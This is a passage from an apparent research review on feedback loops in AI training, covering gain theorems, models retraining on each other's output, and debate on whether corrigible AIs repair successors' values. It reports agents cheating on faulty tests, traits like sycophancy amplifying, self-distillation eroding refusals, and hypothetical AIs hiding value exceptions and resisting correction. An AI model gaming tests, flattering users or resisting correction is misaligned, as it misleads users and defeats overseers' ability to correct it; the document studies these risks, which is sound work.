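For some loops with corrective feedback, another theorem by Zames replaces the limit on the gains with a condition called positivity. Roughly, a part of the loop is positive if its output tends to have the same sign as its input. But when correction comes only once per generation, a correction with the right sign is not always sufficient. In the example above, a correction of twice the error would turn e into −1.5e, which is larger in size than the original error.

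### A matrix of gains

With three or more parts, errors can travel around several loops at once. Dashkovskiy and colleagues collect the gains in a matrix, where the entry in row i and column j bounds how much part j's error contributes to part i's. If each part is input-to-state stable and the gains are linear, the whole system is input-to-state stable when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For the model and judge, the matrix has rows (0, 1.2) and (0.6, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±√0.72, or about ±0.85. With two parts, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of their gains, so it is below 1 exactly when that product is.

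*Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows how to build a Lyapunov function for a whole system by weighting the Lyapunov functions of its parts and taking the largest value. For the model and judge, one such function is the larger of e and 1.41j. Without new errors, it falls by at least 15% each time both update. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) describes a spectral-radius condition that extends to networks with infinitely many parts.

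Checking the loops one at a time is not enough, because errors can grow even when the gains around every loop multiply to less than 1. Suppose a model, a judge and a data filter each have an error of at most 0.55 times the sum of the other two errors. The gains multiply to 0.30 around any loop of two parts and to 0.17 around a loop of three. If all three errors are equal, though, each can become 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 times as large, which is also the spectral radius of the matrix of gains. With gains of 0.4, the spectral radius would be 0.8, and if each part also added an error of 0.02, the errors would settle at no more than 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10.

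If influence runs only one way, as when a judge never learns from the models it scores, there is no loop and errors stay bounded whatever the gains. But two successive parts with gains of 3 and 4 could still turn an error of 0.02 into 0.24.

### Two models trained on each other's output

The small-gain theorem takes the gains as given. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, derive a convergence condition for two models that repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real data, synthetic data from both models, and synthetic data that people have selected. The condition uses the same ratio that governs a single model's retraining, namely the smoothness of the loss times the sensitivity of the data, divided by the curvature. Call this ratio a for the first model and b for the second. A change of size r in the current pair then changes their successors by at most ar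 and br. The overall factor is

κ = the largest of (2a + b)/(1 − a), (a + 2b)/(1 − b) and a + b

If κ is below 1, the two models converge to a stable point, and each round multiplies their combined distance from it by at most κ. With a = b = 0.2, for example, κ is 0.75.

Multiplying out the fractions shows that κ is below 1 exactly when 3a + b and a + 3b are both below 1. Two similar models therefore need ratios below 0.25, while a single model needs only a ratio below 1, partly because the theorem covers every order in which the models might update. Small-gain reasoning gives a weaker condition, a + b < 1, that is also sufficient in any order. Let V be the larger of the first model's distance from the stable point divided by a and the second's divided by b. Updating either model leaves its own term at most (a + b)V, so V shrinks each round if a + b < 1. With a = b = 0.3, κ is about 1.29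 and the theorem does not apply, but V still shrinks by at least 40% per round.

As with a single model, adding real data lowers both ratios. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pair converges to a unique stable point if the share of real data in both training sets exceeds some threshold below 100%. Above this threshold, the models' final alignment differs from what real data alone would produce by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. Alignment here means the average of a reward that represents users' preferences, so the result depends on how well the reward represents them. The proofs also leave out the error from finite samples and, like the single-model theorem, assume strongly convex losses.

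### When curation backfires

Selecting the outputs that people like best raises the average reward over repeated training when there is a single model, but more selection can lower it when there are two.

Suppose the people who select training data for model A favor candid answers, but the candid answers they choose are also short. Stronger selection moves A one unit toward candor and one unit away from detail. Models A and B also learn from each other. If B becomes 1.5 units less candid for each unit of detail A loses, and passes that loss back to A, then A's candor changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 units. Selecting for candor makes A less candid overall because the loss passed back through B is larger than the direct gain.

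The same fall of 0.5 occurs in a worked example by Zhang and colleagues with a text model and an image model. Retraining would not reach the stable point in that example because a pass through both models multiplies some differences by about 1.64. Their simulation with 24 parameters per model does converge. There, more curation of the first model raised the second model's reward when coupling was weak but lowered it when coupling was strong, even though the initial push from curation was favorable at every coupling strength tested.

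They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with a simulated preference for warm colors and the other for cool colors. In each round, each model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 selected images. A second version added 2,000 selected images for the warm model, raising selected images from 50% to 60% of its training data. When at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra selection raised the warm model's reward. In a setting with a larger share from the cool model, the extra selection lowered that reward. When the models took 70% and 80% of their synthetic data from each other, both rewards stayed low and the extra selection made little difference.

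Many generated images became almost uniform blocks of color because this was the easiest way to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests. The experiments show that curation can backfire, but give little indication of how often it would with ordinary preferences.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with two small language models, the usual evaluations missed such influence. One model summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. Their rewards on their own tasks barely changed. But when the researchers gave each model the other task's texts and scored it with its own reward, the rewards rose.

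### Networks of models

An October follow-up, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), extends the analysis to any number of models. Let w_ij be the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, and let k_i be the factor by which model i's retraining can amplify a change in that data. The gain matrix has entries k_i w_ij. If its spectral radius is below 1, models that start close enough to a fixed point converge to it, though the theory doesn't prove that a fixed point exists.

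The amplification factor for each model is

k = λM/(α + λ(α − Lη))

As in the single-model condition, λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, α is the curvature of the training objective, and L bounds how much that curvature varies. M is the greatest sensitivity of the model's training to a change in any model it learns from, and η is now the greatest distance between the model's real data and the output of any such model. In the simplest case, with one parameter and a perfect fit, M = α and η = 0, so k = λ/(1 + λ), which is the synthetic share. Such a network is stable if every model uses some real data. If M is three times α, k is three times the synthetic share, and that share may have to stay below one third to meet the condition.

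When all models have the same k, the spectral radius is also k, whatever the pattern of connections, because each model's shares w_ij add up to 1. The pattern matters when the models' factors differ. For example, if two models have factors of 1.5 and 0.5 and each trains on its own output, the first is unstable. If they exchange outputs completely and the factors stay the same, the spectral radius is √0.75, or about 0.87, and the pair is stable. If each trains on an equal mixture of both outputs, the spectral radius is exactly 1. A model that amplifies errors could therefore benefit from learning from a steadier one. Wei and colleagues suggest giving more real data to the models with the largest factors.

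They also define the gain of a cycle as the geometric mean of the matrix entries along it. Their condition for stability requires every cycle gain to be below 1, but this is not sufficient. For example, three models with k = 1.1 that each learn equally from the other two have the same matrix as the model, judge and filter above. Every cycle gain is 0.55, but the spectral radius is 1.1, so the condition does not guarantee stability. Their description of the cycle with the largest gain as the main influence on the spectral radius can therefore be misleading.

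Wei and colleagues connected four image generators in different patterns and retrained them on CIFAR-10. More synthetic data worsened image quality in every pattern, but neither the pattern nor the strength of the connections alone predicted how much worse it got. Shorter cycles reduced the damage in one comparison on CIFAR-10, but sometimes made instability develop faster on simpler artificial data.

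Exchanging data also makes models more alike. If models exchange data symmetrically and fit their training mixtures exactly, the variance between their average outputs is at most 1/(1 + λμ)² times the variance between their real datasets, where μ measures how well connected the network is. If every model draws equally on all the models, including itself, μ is 1. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data (λ = 1), the variance between outputs is then at most a quarter of the variance between the real datasets. Developers who look for errors by comparing models may then find fewer disagreements, even if the errors remain.

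### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can also influence one another while they work, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Their instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Agents could instead submit correct code or report the fault.

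When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only to 94%. A small-gain analysis would therefore need to model the influence of accepted cheats as a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off.

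Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Some models were also more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated by design. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of other agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings that the test was faulty kept the share to 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the strength of the coupling evidently depends on the task.

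The models' weights never changed, so these figures do not measure a loop gain across generations. The influence carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. An accepted cheat could reach a successor if developers included it in training data, but Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

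## Experiments on which tendencies fade, persist or grow

Vaid's agents influenced one another while their weights stayed fixed. Four other studies from 2026 changed the weights, mostly by training models on their own output, and measured how a tendency changed. Planted traits usually faded or held steady when each new model started afresh and imitated its predecessor's text. Growth was worst when a model kept its changed weights and continued to generate its own training data, although some loops of that kind caused no growth.

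### Traits planted in the first model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in open models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The traits were sycophancy, harmful advice, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. The researchers first trained a seed model on a small set of examples of one trait. Each later model was a fresh copy of the original model trained on the previous model's answers to everyday questions, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

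Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each generation's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for strength of the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onward scored at least 15 points above the seed model. This margin keeps noise in the ratings from being counted as growth, but it also hides slow growth. With a seed score of 40 and a loop gain of 1.05, a run would not reach the threshold until the seventh cycle. A run whose seed model scores above 85 cannot reach it at all.

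Most traits decayed or stayed about level. Results were erratic with small datasets. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The mystical tone held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in other runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. Even a gain of 1.05 per cycle would be visible over 20 cycles, because it would more than double a moderate score.

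In another setting, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate how generated text enters pretraining data. Across three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 trials (about 4%) met the definition of amplification.

Roe and colleagues also reran the cases of growth from the question-and-answer setting with new random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained the seed model. The second figure probably overstates how fragile the growth is. For hopelessness, two extra training examples could raise a seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, so a retrained seed model often lacked the trait, and later training had nothing to amplify. When the seed model was kept the same, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns, and superstitious optimism in none of 20.

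When a trait did grow, the model usually became incoherent. One model scored nearly perfectly for superstitious optimism by answering almost entirely in emoji, and the models that scored highest for hopelessness repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to deploy such a model. The most sycophantic models were a troubling exception, because they remained fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

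### Carried-over weights and fresh starts

Tendencies often grew under direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version best. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. Most of these models stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

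The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

A simplified model shows why the starting weights matter. Let u_n be the amount by which the trait in generation n exceeds its level in the original model. Suppose that a round of preference training strengthens the trait by c times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which is c u_n. Then

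carried-over weights: u_(n+1) = u_n + c u_n = (1 + c)u_n

fresh start: u_(n+1) = c u_n

With c = 0.5, a trait that starts 4 points above the original level is 20 points above it after four more cycles if the weights carry over, but only 0.25 points above it if each cycle starts afresh. The trait grows for any positive c if the weights carry over, but only for c above 1 if each cycle starts afresh.

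Carrying weights forward does not by itself amplify a tendency. Roe and colleagues trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it, and found no amplification. In their question-and-answer training, hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 reruns with carried-over weights, compared with 20 of 30 with fresh starts. Imitation changes a model little when the model already writes the text it is learning from, whereas preference training keeps pushing it away from the older model's answers.

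This suggests that developers should limit how many preference-training cycles build directly on one another. But the evidence comes from small datasets and single-turn conversations, and the main preference experiments used only one small model. User feedback might also push less consistently in one direction than a rule that always prefers the newest answers.

### Safe models that became compliant

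Abdel Sadek and colleagues made models much more compliant with harmful requests without first planting any tendency in them. They repeatedly self-distilled each model with a harmless cue, using the student as the next teacher after each update. With only 20 training prompts, this raised compliance on 440 other harmful requests from less than a third to 94% in Phi-4 14B and 97% in Qwen3 14B.

Phi-4 reached this level after 80 small updates and Qwen3 after 120. If every update had the same effect, each would have raised the odds of compliance by only 4 or 5%, which a test of one generation would probably miss.

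Two controls suggest that the harm came from the loop, in which the teacher changes along with its student. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher, so that the student kept learning from the original model's safe answers. It fell slightly when they trained the models directly on those answers.

Compliance rose less, though still by a large amount, in other versions of the experiment. The highest figures come from runs in which the teacher wrote the answers after seeing the cue. When the student wrote them, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. Replacing the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user told to accept refusals raised compliance to as much as 64% in Qwen3 14B. Harmless prompts in the training set gave uneven protection. When they made up three quarters of the set, Qwen3 14B still reached 72% compliance if the teacher wrote the answers,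 but only 14% if the student did. Phi-4 reached at least 75% either way.

Unlike most of the planted-trait models, these models did not lose coherence. Their accuracy in mathematics and in following instructions stayed about the same, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the problem. The contrast is partly due to selection, because the researchers excluded versions that gave nonsensical answers more than 5% of the time and then chose the remaining version with the highest harmful compliance on a validation set. The reported figures are therefore peaks, and longer training eventually made the models produce nonsense.

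The effect also increased with model size in the Qwen3 family. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became less compliant, while compliance of the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 64 percentage points. Smaller models were more compliant at the start, which left less room for an increase. The 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rose by 66 points, so the trend seems to level off among the largest models.

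Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes how the teacher begins an answer and that the loop builds on this change. In support, they found that the trained models differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of each answer, where a refusal typically begins. They didn't test the explanation directly, for example by preventing those first tokens from changing. They also suggest that larger models react more strongly to the cue, which is plausible but untested.

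### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers often train models to give consistent answers, for instance by having them imitate their most confident answer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given a flaw.

Five of the methods create new training answers:

- Self-confidence keeps the answer that the model considers most probable out of three.
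- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model reaches the same conclusion in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and adds the grade to the training text.

The other two methods train the model to give the same response, or to process the prompt the same way internally, whether or not the prompt contains a biasing phrase.

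The four flaws were reward hacking (satisfying a test without doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misconduct after training on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice), reliance on a spurious correlation, and sycophancy. For each model, Africa and Mani measured how often the flaw appeared before and after one pass of consistency training. The table shows the share of runs in which the flaw became less common.

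| Flaw | Average rate before | Fell, all runs | Fell, 70-billion-parameter models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | 0% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | 100% |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | 40% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment generally fell, while sycophancy rose. But in the largest models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points, so the direction of change does not depend on the flaw alone. The evidence at that size is thin, with ten runs per flaw and one random seed. The change in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Among models with 8 billion parameters, sycophancy rose by 20 points in a base version of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

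The two methods that target biasing phrases produced the largest improvements, lowering reward hacking by about 50 points. However, the resulting models averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from lost ability.

Reducing the planted flaw did not make models safer in general. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

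### How choosing the best answer changes a flaw

Africa and Mani derive a rule for methods that generate k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) (eta) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. The highest of k independent scores is at most t only if all k scores are, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(score ≤ t)^k

The probability that the best of k answers scores at most t is never greater than P(score ≤ t), so choosing the best answer shifts scores upward, and a larger k shifts them further. The chosen answers' misalignment rate is the average of η, the misalignment rate at each score, over these higher scores. Selection therefore increases misalignment if η rises with the score and reduces it if η falls.

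For example, suppose that 30% of a model's answers score high and are misaligned 40% of the time, while the rest are misaligned 10% of the time. The base rate is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

With four answers, the chance that at least one scores high is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. The chosen answer is then misaligned with probability

0.76 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

The table compares this with the opposite case, in which high-scoring answers are misaligned 10% of the time and the rest 40%.

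| Answers to choose from | High scorers are worse | High scorers are better |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19% | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 8 | 38% | 12% |
| 16 | 40% | 10% |

If a successor reproduced the chosen answers exactly, 76% of its answers would score high. Choosing the best of four again would bring misalignment to almost 40%, where it would stop, because the score doesn't distinguish good high-scoring answers from bad ones. Africa and Mani did not test a second pass.

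A developer could use the rule before training by checking whether high-scoring answers are misaligned more often. But selection explained only part of the results in the experiments. For most combinations of method and flaw, the misalignment rate differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Selecting among those answers cannot change the rate by more than that, yet diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by an average of 28 points.

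Training without choosing among several answers often reduced reward hacking at least as much. In one model, self-rewarding reduced it by 22% with one answer per prompt and by 7% with sixteen. Africa and Mani also trained models on their own most likely answers without scoring them, and reward hacking fell in 70% of runs. They conclude that the main cause is the overall difference between the new training text and the model's usual output. The source of the text also mattered. When they replaced half of the training answers with answers from a stronger model, the reduction shrank from 25% to 2%.

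Sycophancy is harder to explain. Training on the most likely answers left its average rate nearly unchanged, while four of the five methods that create new answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to scoring and selection. But self-refinement, which raised sycophancy the most, rewrites a single draft rather than choosing among answers, so their rule cannot explain its increase. The comparison also used few runs, and most of the methods sampled their answers more randomly than the baseline did.

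They hypothesize more broadly that consistency training strengthens coherent tendencies and weakens brittle ones. A sycophantic model agrees with the user in much the same way everywhere, while reward hacking takes a different form in each task. As evidence, they found that the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because this compares two models, it doesn't directly measure how stable either tendency is within a single model.

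### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Scoring can act only on what an answer reveals, but a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe work by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, produced number sequences or code. Student models trained on this material acquired the trait, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. A developer who filtered the material by topic would find nothing about owls to remove.

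Subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, so it doesn't explain why models that began by refusing harmful requests became compliant. It might help preserve a flaw once one exists, though.

It's unclear how reliably such transmission occurs. Africa and Mani planned to include it as a fifth flaw, but dropped it because fewer than 20% of 25 runs produced a measurable preference. Their training examples placed number sequences alongside questions about a favorite animal and gave "owl" as the answer. Because these examples stated the preference openly, the failures are weak evidence about transmission through unrelated data.

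### A smaller change in the weights that did more harm

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) shows that the distance a model moves during training is not always a reliable warning sign. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while in use to retain information from text too old for its attention window. If the model also writes the text it learns from, each update affects the text used for the next one.

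Luo and colleagues gave a model with about 125 million parameters the beginning of a book, then had it generate about 100,000 tokens and updated it after every 1,024. At intervals, they measured its loss on human-written text from the same book, where a higher loss means worse prediction. They compared this closed loop with three alternatives.

| Training during use | Relative movement of the weights | Final loss on human text |
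|---|---:|---:|
| Learns from human text | 0.0176 | 3.32 |
| Learns from a frozen model's text | 0.0139 | 3.75 |
| Learns from its own text (closed loop) | 0.0086 | 6.51 |
| Reads its own text but discards those updates | 0.0050 | 3.68 |

The closed loop moved the weights less than learning from human text or a frozen model's text did, but it did far more harm. Its loss was 2.83 higher than that of the model that discarded its updates, so it typically gave the correct next token about one-seventeenth of the probability that model did. A monitor that tracked only distance from the starting weights would have ranked the model that learned from human text as the most worrying, although that model predicted best.

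As in self-distillation, freezing the generator nearly eliminated the problem, removing more than 98% of the harm in a matched comparison for both the 125-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model. The frozen generator's text was also synthetic, so synthetic text alone cannot explain the failure.

The damage built up gradually. Early in the stream, the closed loop performed about as well as the model that discarded its updates. Luo and colleagues then made pairs of identical copies at several points and let only one copy keep its next update. The update improved prediction of the text it came from but worsened prediction of the next human passage. This worsening grew from 0.006 for the first generated passage to 0.113 for the ninety-seventh.

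Most of the late harm came from a few sequences. In a test at the final position, the median harm from learning from the degraded text was 0.006, but the mean was 0.75. All the values above 0.5 came from 4 of the 24 source sequences. A developer who examined a few typical runs could easily conclude that the loop was harmless.

The harm also occurred in a 3-billion-parameter model, though it was smaller. It occurred in Qwen3-4B with a standard training method too, but a learning rate one tenth as large produced no clear effect. All these experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not their values, so they show how feedback can damage a model but not whether honesty or obedience would deteriorate in the same way.

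### What distinguishes growth from decay

The studies differ in what passes between generations, what shapes the training data, and which tendency the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What carries over | What shapes the data | Tendency | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Text only | Predecessor's output | Planted traits | Faded or held steady |
| Roe and colleagues, continuous document training | Weights and text | Model's own output | Planted traits | No growth |
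| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Weights and text | Newest answers preferred to original ones | Planted traits | Grew, depending on the trait |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training with fresh starts | Text only | Newest answers preferred to original ones | Planted traits | Little or no growth |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Weights and text | Harmless cue given to the teacher | Compliance with harmful requests | Grew sharply |
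| Africa and Mani | Weights, for one pass | Agreement, scoring or revision | Planted flaws | Sycophancy rose, two others fell |
| Luo and colleagues | Weights and text | Model's own output | Error in predicting human text | Grew over many updates |

Starting each new model fresh from the original seems protective in the direct comparison under preference training. Repeated imitation from a fresh start also fits the theory of iterated learning, in which successive models drift back toward what the original model favored. But if the original model has a flaw, every fresh start restores it.

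When weights do carry over, whether the generator changes seems to matter most. In both studies that froze the generator, most or all of the harm disappeared, even though the student kept its weights and continued to learn. However, traits did not grow in continuous document training, which had both carried-over weights and a changing generator. This may be because nothing pushed the model in a particular direction, whereas the cue and the preference for newer answers did so in other experiments. But nothing obvious pushed the models in the test-time training study either, and their harm took dozens of updates to become visible. Another possible reason, then, is that the document experiment ended too soon.

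No study has varied these factors one at a time while measuring the same tendency. Researchers have not repeated the self-distillation experiment starting each round from a fresh model, which would show whether the rise in compliance depends on carried-over weights. They also have not tested a planted trait over dozens of small updates with and without a cue, which would separate the effect of a consistent push from the effect of more updates.

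The effect of model size is equally unsettled. Larger models became more compliant under self-distillation, and reward hacking reversed direction in the largest models under consistency training. But test-time training did the least harm in the largest of the three main models tested. Africa and Mani expect consistency training to strengthen deliberate deception, because they think deception would behave like a coherent flaw, but they did not test this.

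## Whether an AI would repair its successor's values

People designed the training in these experiments and the models supplied text or scores, so no model decided what its successor should value. As AI systems take over more of the design work, they could start making that decision. An AI that tried to correct the flaws it inherited could bring the loop gain below 1, but one that tried to preserve its own values would also pass on its flaws, keeping the gain at about 1.

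### Copying values and correcting them

An AI that designs its successor could aim for the values people intended, its own current values, or the values of the model that built it. These are the same only if every model in the lineage so far has had the intended values.

Suppose each AI copies its own present values, and each copy adds a small error d. Then

e_(n+1) = e_n + d

This is the earlier recurrence with a gain of exactly 1, because the copying process never uses the intended values and so cannot correct drift away from them. Copying errors in the same direction add up in full. Random errors partly cancel, but if each has a standard deviation of σ, the typical drift still grows to σ√n after n generations.

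An AI that aims for its predecessor's values follows the rule e_(n+1) = e_(n−1) + d, which halves the speed of the drift without stopping it. Using the first model as a permanent reference would stop the drift but preserve that model's own error. Only an AI that aims for the intended values reduces inherited error. If it removes a share k of the error in each generation, then

e_(n+1) = (1 − k)e_n + d

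and the error floor is d/k. The table compares these policies for an initial error of 0.05, a copying error of 0.005 and k = 0.2.

| What each AI aims for | Generation 0 | Generation 10 | Generation 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own present values | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Its predecessor's values | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| The first model's values | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| The intended values | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

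The last row assumes that the AI knows the intended values. If its estimate of them is off by b, the floor rises to b + d/k. With b = 0.03, the floor is 0.055, which is no better than copying the first model.

### Christiano's argument

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some AI systems would aim for their overseers' values even if their own were imperfect. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an error in those preferences persists, or gets worse if later agents also make copying errors. A corrigible agent, which accepts and assists correction, prefers successors that share its overseers' preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it can still tell that the overseers would want it to understand them better. A range of imperfect starting points would therefore lead to acceptable outcomes,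 and Christiano calls this range "a broad basin of attraction".

This argument applies to an AI that is wrong about what its overseers want but still cares what they want. In the proposal, the AI acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, which include being able to switch it off. An AI that accepted correction only as a means to a shared long-term goal would be much less safe, because a slight difference in goals would give it a reason to resist. Errors are corrected as the AI learns about its overseers, the overseers object to what they dislike, and the AI designs its successor accordingly. The fixed point of this process is a system that wants what its overseers want, including anything they are wrong about.

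Christiano expects the crucial predictions, about what people would object to, to be easy for an AI. Judging whether a plan misleads someone takes less skill than devising the deception, so a more capable AI should be better at anticipating objections. This reasoning mostly concerns situations like those in training, and Christiano acknowledges that learned corrigibility could fail elsewhere. Some small changes to a mind would also move it away from corrigibility, so developers would have to design systems in which such changes are unlikely.

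### How broad the basin could be

Christiano describes the argument as "not at all formal", but a toy model can show what it requires. Let u be an AI's shortfall in corrigibility, from 0 for an AI that is fully corrigible to 1 for one that is not corrigible at all. Suppose that each AI repairs a share 1 − u of the shortfall when it designs its successor, and that each generation adds new damage δ (delta). Then

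u_(n+1) = u_n − (1 − u_n)u_n + δ = u_n² + δ

with u capped at 1. For small δ, this rule has two fixed points below 1. The lower one is where corrigible lineages settle, and the upper one is the edge of the basin.

| New damage δ | Shortfall where the lineage settles | Largest shortfall from which it recovers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | just under 0.9 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | just under 0.8 |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | just under 0.7 |
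| above 0.25 | 1 | none |

With little new damage, the basin is so broad that even an AI that starts with a shortfall of 0.85 has corrigible descendants. As the damage increases, lineages settle at a larger shortfall and the upper edge of the basin falls, until the two meet at δ = 0.25. Above that value, even a fully corrigible first AI has descendants that lose corrigibility entirely. These results depend on a willing AI being able to find everything that needs repair. If it can find only half, the basin disappears at δ = 0.125.

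Even simple software can accept correction. Hobson (2022), in *On corrigibility and its basin*, starts with trivial programs and works up to one that runs a Python script. A similar example from online discussion of the basin is a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can replace even an awkward programming language, as long as the probe still accepts updates. But if they upload software that does not work, the probe may be unable to receive a fix.

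### Whether every kind of drift is corrected

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that a corrigible AI would catch every kind of drift. If a mind can drift in 1,000 independent ways and the AI has a 99.9% chance of correcting each one, it has about a 37% chance of correcting them all.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this form of argument proves too much, because it would also show that AI is unlikely to be dangerous, since a dangerous system would have to remain dangerous under drift in every direction. If an intelligent AI avoids every change it recognizes as harmful, the 1,000 cases are not independent, and a single explanation may cover them all. Another participant added that actual updates probably fall in relatively few directions, so the AI needs to be stable only along those.

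Byrnes answered that the argument still needs a positive reason to expect correction. Training tends to lower whatever loss it measures, so a reliable way to measure corrigibility could create a basin of attraction. Without that measure, the argument relies on the AI monitoring itself. A change to the AI could weaken that monitoring, its wish to remain corrigible, or its understanding of what corrigibility means.

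In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI studies its supervisor to be more helpful and learns how much the supervisor loves a close friend. Because the AI tends to adopt the supervisor's attitudes, it also comes to care about the friend. It then resolves to obey the supervisor unless the supervisor turns against the friend. This exception may never matter in practice, but the AI now has a reason to hide it and to resist having it removed.

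Shah regards this as ordinary goal drift, which could affect an AI with any goal, and expects more intelligent systems to be better at preventing it. Byrnes agrees that the problem is general, but asks whether an AI would learn to keep its goals stable before or after it became capable enough to be dangerous. Their disagreement is largely about which would happen first. The training experiments do not settle this because none of the models in them was trying to keep its goals stable.

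The discussion also distinguished the claim that a corrigible AI stays corrigible after a small disturbance from the claim that a partly corrigible AI helps to complete its own corrigibility. In terms of Lyapunov functions, the first claim concerns stability near a fixed point and the second concerns the size of the basin of attraction. The example of the friend challenges the first claim.

Byrnes challenges the second by imagining an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it will not let the frogs of the Amazon go extinct. It would pass almost any behavioral test, so its value error measured by behavior would be close to zero. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. An AI can therefore be very close to corrigible on one measure and still be outside the basin.

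### Flaws that tests do not reveal

The image of a basin can also make it hard to distinguish an AI that corrects itself from one that engineers repeatedly test and repair. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argues that repeated testing and repair quickly fixes the flaws that tests can detect and then "runs out of fuel", leaving flaws that appear only under conditions the tests cannot reproduce. Gillen compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake when it will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI faces the equivalent of the storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned itself and thought at length about its own goals.

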